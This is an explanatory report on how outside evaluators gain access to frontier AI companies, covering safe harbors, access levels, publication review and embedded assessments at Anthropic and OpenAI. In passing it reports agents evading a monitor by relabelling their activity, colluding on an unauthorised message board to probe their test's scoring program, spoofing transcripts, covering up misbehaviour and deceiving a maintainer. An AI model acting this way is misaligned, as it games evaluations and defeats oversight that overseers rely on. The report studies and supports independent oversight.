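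The technical safe harbor would not clearly have prevented Anthropic's pause in outside cybersecurity tests that summer, because it covers penalties against particular accounts. A developer needs to be able to halt a dangerous kind of test quickly, but it could also promise to tell evaluators what they must fix and when it will review the pause. That would make it harder to turn a short pause into a permanent closure.

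### Attackers who pose as researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor would not protect a criminal who asks a model for help with a cyberattack and claims to be testing it. It would cover only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, which someone who used a jailbreak to rob a bank could not do.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, since a lawsuit comes after the testing, but it is less convincing for the technical one. A developer that sees a suspicious series of prompts has to decide immediately whether to block the account, and it may not learn who was behind them until the damage is done. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, so they propose advance approval or a quick appeal instead of a blanket ban on suspensions.

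The risk has also grown since they assessed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In 2026, models that Irregular was testing broke into a real company's website by mistake, so an attacker with an open account could now do more harm in a day. That strengthens the case for vetting people before they test a model's ability to hack or to help make weapons. The added risk matters little for studies of bias or election misinformation, where an impostor has almost nothing to gain.

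### People the company cannot speak for

A developer's safe harbor binds only the developer. Prosecutors can still bring charges, and someone else whose computer was damaged can still sue. Some tests are themselves illegal, such as generating sexual images of children, which is a crime in many countries even when the purpose is to find out whether a model will do it.

Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to protect responsible testing too, either by passing laws or by telling prosecutors not to bring charges. In November 2025 the British government proposed a narrow version, which would let approved organisations check whether AI models can produce child abuse images. Such a law can protect testers from prosecution, which no company can do, but it takes much longer to obtain than a company's permission.

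A safe harbor should leave some outsiders with the right to complain. During AISI's test, an agent tried to deceive an open-source maintainer who had no agreement with AISI or Anthropic. If the agent had damaged the maintainer's project, a promise between those two organisations would have been a poor reason to deny compensation.

### Access that a company never gave

A company can also frustrate a study without suing the researcher or suspending an account. Academics told the Copyright Office that developers may limit how much usage a researcher can buy, change the model during a study without saying so, or refuse to reveal which model is answering. They may also stop showing the scores a model gives each possible next word, which researchers use to see how close the model came to a different answer.

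A company could also close an API to everyone, as Facebook did in 2018 with much of its public data. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to limit research on the grounds that it is against their interests, but it would be hard to show that a company citing privacy or security had broken that promise.

Longpre and colleagues present the technical safe harbor as a precondition for earlier and deeper access. It would let a researcher keep testing a public model after finding something embarrassing. But it would not have given AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1, or let anyone read the training records or internal messages that could show how a fault arose. To see those, an evaluator needs an agreement with the company that holds them.

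## How independent can evaluators working inside AI companies be?

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can study training records, monitoring systems and unreleased models that other outsiders never see. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has since let in a team from METR, while OpenAI has begun with narrower pilots. The evaluators in OpenAI's pilots reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI decides much of what they can see and can remove some of their evidence before publication.

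### What evaluators lacked before autumn 2026

Most outside evaluators used to test a model through an API, often for about a week before its release. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues divided evaluators' possible access into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company shares | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs, read outputs and reasoning, test versions without safeguards | The product's built-in instructions, topics left out of training, brief statements about its own test results | At least 20 business days |
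| AL2 | Also retrain the model on new data and see how likely it was to choose each word | Also tool settings and a detailed account of its test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also a breakdown of the training data and full records of its own tests | More than 20 business days |

By then, companies had occasionally given evaluators parts of AL2, but no outside evaluator had tried AL3 on a model with private weights. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, both part of AL1.

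Deeper access can reveal rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, and an evaluator has time for 200. The chance of never seeing the answer is:

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

An evaluator who can see how likely the model was to choose each word can estimate the probability of a particular answer even if the model never gives it. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already offer AL2 safely.

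Evaluators also had to accept some of what companies told them without checking it. OpenAI once assured METR that OpenAI's own results did not contradict METR's findings, but seeing those results would have been more useful.

Even AL3 mainly covers the model, not the internal systems that its developer uses to catch misbehaviour.

### An edit during publication review

Many agreements let the company read a report before release and ask for changes, a right known as publication review. This can affect what readers learn, as one of METR's reports shows.

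In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release. The experiments tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. In one of the most urgent, METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for dangerous abilities. OpenAI did not publish any criteria. It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them.

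METR's post on the review originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI treats the contents of drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove this. METR agreed and disclosed the edit in a footnote, adding that its conclusions had not changed.

OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since few people would share a rough draft if reviewers could publish its contents. But the comparison was part of METR's account of how OpenAI had responded to the recommendation about criteria, so readers lost some of the evidence on the issue that still worried METR. They know that evidence is missing only because METR was free to say so.

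### The first evaluators inside the companies

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. One monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and an agent could evade it by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's internal systems, and testing the model through an API would not have revealed it.

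METR also studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. They could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report itself. METR removed some supporting context from the report and did not mark every omission.

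METR's next embedded investigation followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. METR was not paid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

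Even if all three investigators had spent all six of their days on site reading, each would have needed to get through thousands of messages a day:

70,000 ÷ (3 × 6) ≈ 3,900

They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data.

OpenAI had planned on two days but agreed to further visits when the investigators had questions about the data. It was stricter about the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, but Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the scope as June 26 to July 13. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own report for what the company did in the days after July 13.

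OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says on its first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This assurance has some value because the investigators knew what was missing. But much still depended on OpenAI's restraint, since the terms would have allowed far heavier cuts.

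### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, a security risk or shared in confidence by others, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged employee-like access on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

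"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because a company's employees do not all see the same things. Charnock and colleagues propose a more useful one in their September paper. Evaluators should see what the company's own staff see when they assess the same risks, or what its senior alignment researchers see. They set several other conditions:

- **Continuous access.** AI companies change their internal systems so often that a finding from a three-week visit can soon be out of date.
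- **Reasons for refusals.** The company should grant requests for more access unless it has a specific reason not to, and should tell the evaluator what that reason is.
- **Regular reports.** Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months. They should control the text and say whether redactions affected their conclusions.
- **A route to the board.** Evaluators should be able to take serious problems to the company's board or a similar body, and the company should publish its response to their recommendations.

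The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, also wants evaluators to control their own reports. It says they should disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess, and refuse any payment that depends on the result.

Other industries already have inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant, and the banking regulator keeps examiners permanently at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors work for the government, so a plant or bank that dislikes their findings can't end the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, made voluntary promises, which they could withdraw.

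OpenAI soon set out its own conditions. On September 22 it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Like the delays in safe harbor proposals, this delay is better suited to a flaw that an agent could exploit, such as the one in Anthropic's monitor, than to a finding that a company has overstated how well its tests work.

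AI companies also made voluntary commitments to the US government under the White House Accord. Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). A company can hire an auditor without giving it employee-like access, so it could probably meet that deadline without keeping the September pledges.

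Anthropic announced in October that METR's team had started work. METR has also continued to review Anthropic's published risk reports, and in November it examined what Anthropic had written about using AI to develop AI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the review raised concerns in the field about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself. METR's close work with Anthropic evidently did not stop it from publishing an alarming review.

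### OpenAI's November pilot

METR had also returned to OpenAI. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

OpenAI announced a larger programme on November 16. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it involves four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. It will look at training, testing and use inside OpenAI.
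- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed during its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will monitor and help debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

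Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they all work full time, that is two person-years of work, compared with the three weeks METR's employee spent at Anthropic in March.

The table compares four arrangements, as far as their terms are known. The second column gives the terms Amodei pledged in September.

| | METR at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
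|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agents' behaviour | Anthropic's safety practices | Attempts by models to escape control | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Length | Six days | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Payment | None | — | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Contact with staff | Questions about the data | Desks in Anthropic's offices | Approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Not among the listed terms |
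| What the company can redact | Nearly all non-public information | Sensitive information, but not findings for being unfavourable | Confidential information, but not findings for being unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Internal-only models | No queries to the main model involved | — | Access to some unreleased models | Access to at least one, but no published results |
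| Disputes | Could say when redactions mattered | — | Can say when OpenAI won't confirm a claim | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had but is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

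In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and considered the assessors credible, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noted that the company had not mentioned Altman's pledge, and feared it was backing away from the pledge.

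OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. Starting small is sensible when nobody has much experience hosting evaluators, and Anthropic did the same in March. But Altman promised employee-like access rather than a pilot, and OpenAI has set no public date for providing it.

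### Contact with staff and the October dismissals

Employees can tell an evaluator which records exist and which tests they don't trust. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company let it interview key employees, according to METR's account at the time. OpenAI's pilot is more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

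OpenAI keeps a list of employees who may speak freely with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

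The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days, Apollo can check the monitor's records, and if they show the gap, it doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation. But if the engineer says that the team no longer trusts one of its own tests, there may be no record to check. The rule therefore works better for events than for staff's doubts, which may be what an evaluator most needs to hear about.

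The case for keeping evaluators out of Slack is stronger. Charnock and colleagues list internal messages as a possible source of evidence but point out that channels often mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated business plans. Staff might also move sensitive conversations elsewhere if they knew evaluators were reading. OpenAI could partly address this concern by opening only the channels where staff discuss safety tests.

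OpenAI made the issue more sensitive in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks before announcing the pilot. The company said they had breached its information-handling policy. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors narrower access.

Both accounts could be true, since a company can have good reason to dismiss people for mishandling information and still draw too broad a lesson from the case. The limits on contact with staff are consistent with what the researchers feared, but the timing does not show that the dismissals led to those limits. OpenAI had already kept broad redaction rights over METR's report in August, so it might have written similar terms for the pilot anyway.

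The dismissals could also affect what the remaining staff tell reviewers. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may withhold information from reviewers for psychological, organisational or legal reasons. Employees whose colleagues have just lost their jobs over an information policy have an obvious reason to be careful around outsiders, even in conversations OpenAI has approved. Agreements can help by stating that they preserve employees' and evaluators' legal rights as whistleblowers.

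### Can a company choose its own evaluator?

OpenAI chose all four organisations in its pilot, and each Transluce employee who takes part needs its approval. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. In nuclear inspections, a country can similarly object to an individual inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect its industrial secrets. But the country can't replace the agency with a friendlier one, whereas OpenAI can invite different evaluators next time.

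Evaluators who hope to return may therefore soften their reports. OpenAI and Transluce have not settled the details of their 2027 assessment, and OpenAI will receive Transluce's first report before publication. If OpenAI waits to see that report before agreeing to the second stage, Transluce will have a reason to avoid offending OpenAI. They could remove much of this pressure by agreeing on the terms of the second stage before Transluce finishes the first report. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, or having colleagues outside the company check their findings.

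Money can create similar pressure. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but evaluators who work for free need other funders. METR can afford to work for free more easily than most because it secured funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public has less reason to treat it as an independent check.

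The company's control over publication is the harder problem. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. Apollo's terms are better because they rule out redacting a finding just for being unfavourable, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports a finding.

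Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests misses 40% of deceptive answers, and OpenAI insists on removing the figure. Transluce controls the rest of its report, so it could still write that the test is unreliable and that OpenAI removed important evidence. But readers would not learn how unreliable the test was, and if OpenAI disputed the conclusion, they could not judge who was right.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide more. If Transluce found that an internal model might carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it could not publish the result. It could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report. The committee oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation, so it may be able to get the problem fixed, but people outside OpenAI who might be harmed would not know to protect themselves.

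### Reporting what the company refused

Evaluators can partly answer these criticisms by disclosing the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo calls its right to explain its limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too much, since a long list of refusals would be embarrassing. It also helps readers decide how far to trust a report. If Transluce asks for all the transcripts from a test and OpenAI provides only those from its final week, readers will know not to rely on conclusions about the earlier weeks.

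But evaluators can ask only for things they know about. The academics who studied the 2020 election with Meta had the same problem, which is partly why their observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Embedded evaluators are better placed, because they may come across records they didn't know existed while working with the company's systems. They are less likely to do so if their access is narrow or the list of approved employees is short.

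Some secrecy is also justified. A detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses could help someone evade it, and competitors could benefit from reading about a company's training methods. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but such incidents give companies a reason to keep their most sensitive files on their own premises.

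Companies can protect many secrets without controlling what evaluators conclude. They can let evaluators read sensitive files only on company computers, forbid them to take copies away, and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. These rules limit how information leaves a company, so the company has less need to restrict what evaluators can see.

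Evaluators may also want protection from lawsuits, since the company could accuse them of exceeding their permission. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the agreement include a legal safe harbor for work within its scope. A company may also worry that an evaluator's notes could later be used against it, since a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the company of demands for their notes where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

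### What common standards would add

Each of these agreements has its own terms, which makes it hard to tell how much weight to give a report. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, such as enough technical access for evaluators to assess whatever they are making claims about. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend sharing, where relevant, information such as the company's earlier test results, details of how it trained the model, and weaknesses it already knows about.

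Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare what OpenAI allowed Transluce with what Anthropic allowed METR, and notice when a company offered unusually poor terms. AEF-1 can't force a company to meet its conditions, but evaluators can cite it when they negotiate. It also partly answers OpenAI's remark that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, although it covers outside evaluations generally and does not settle questions such as who may read Slack.

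*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper that described "gray-box" access, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. On this scale, a six-week pilot with selected records would rank near the bottom, however skilled the evaluators were. Permanent access to a company's systems could rank higher if the evaluators could check that the records they saw were complete and genuine.

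AI agents, as well as companies, may falsify the records that evaluators rely on. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR's team examined after the Hugging Face attack were spoofed. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most critical security systems. An evaluator with full access and freedom to publish could still reach the wrong conclusion if an agent had altered the records, so evaluators also need to test the recording systems.
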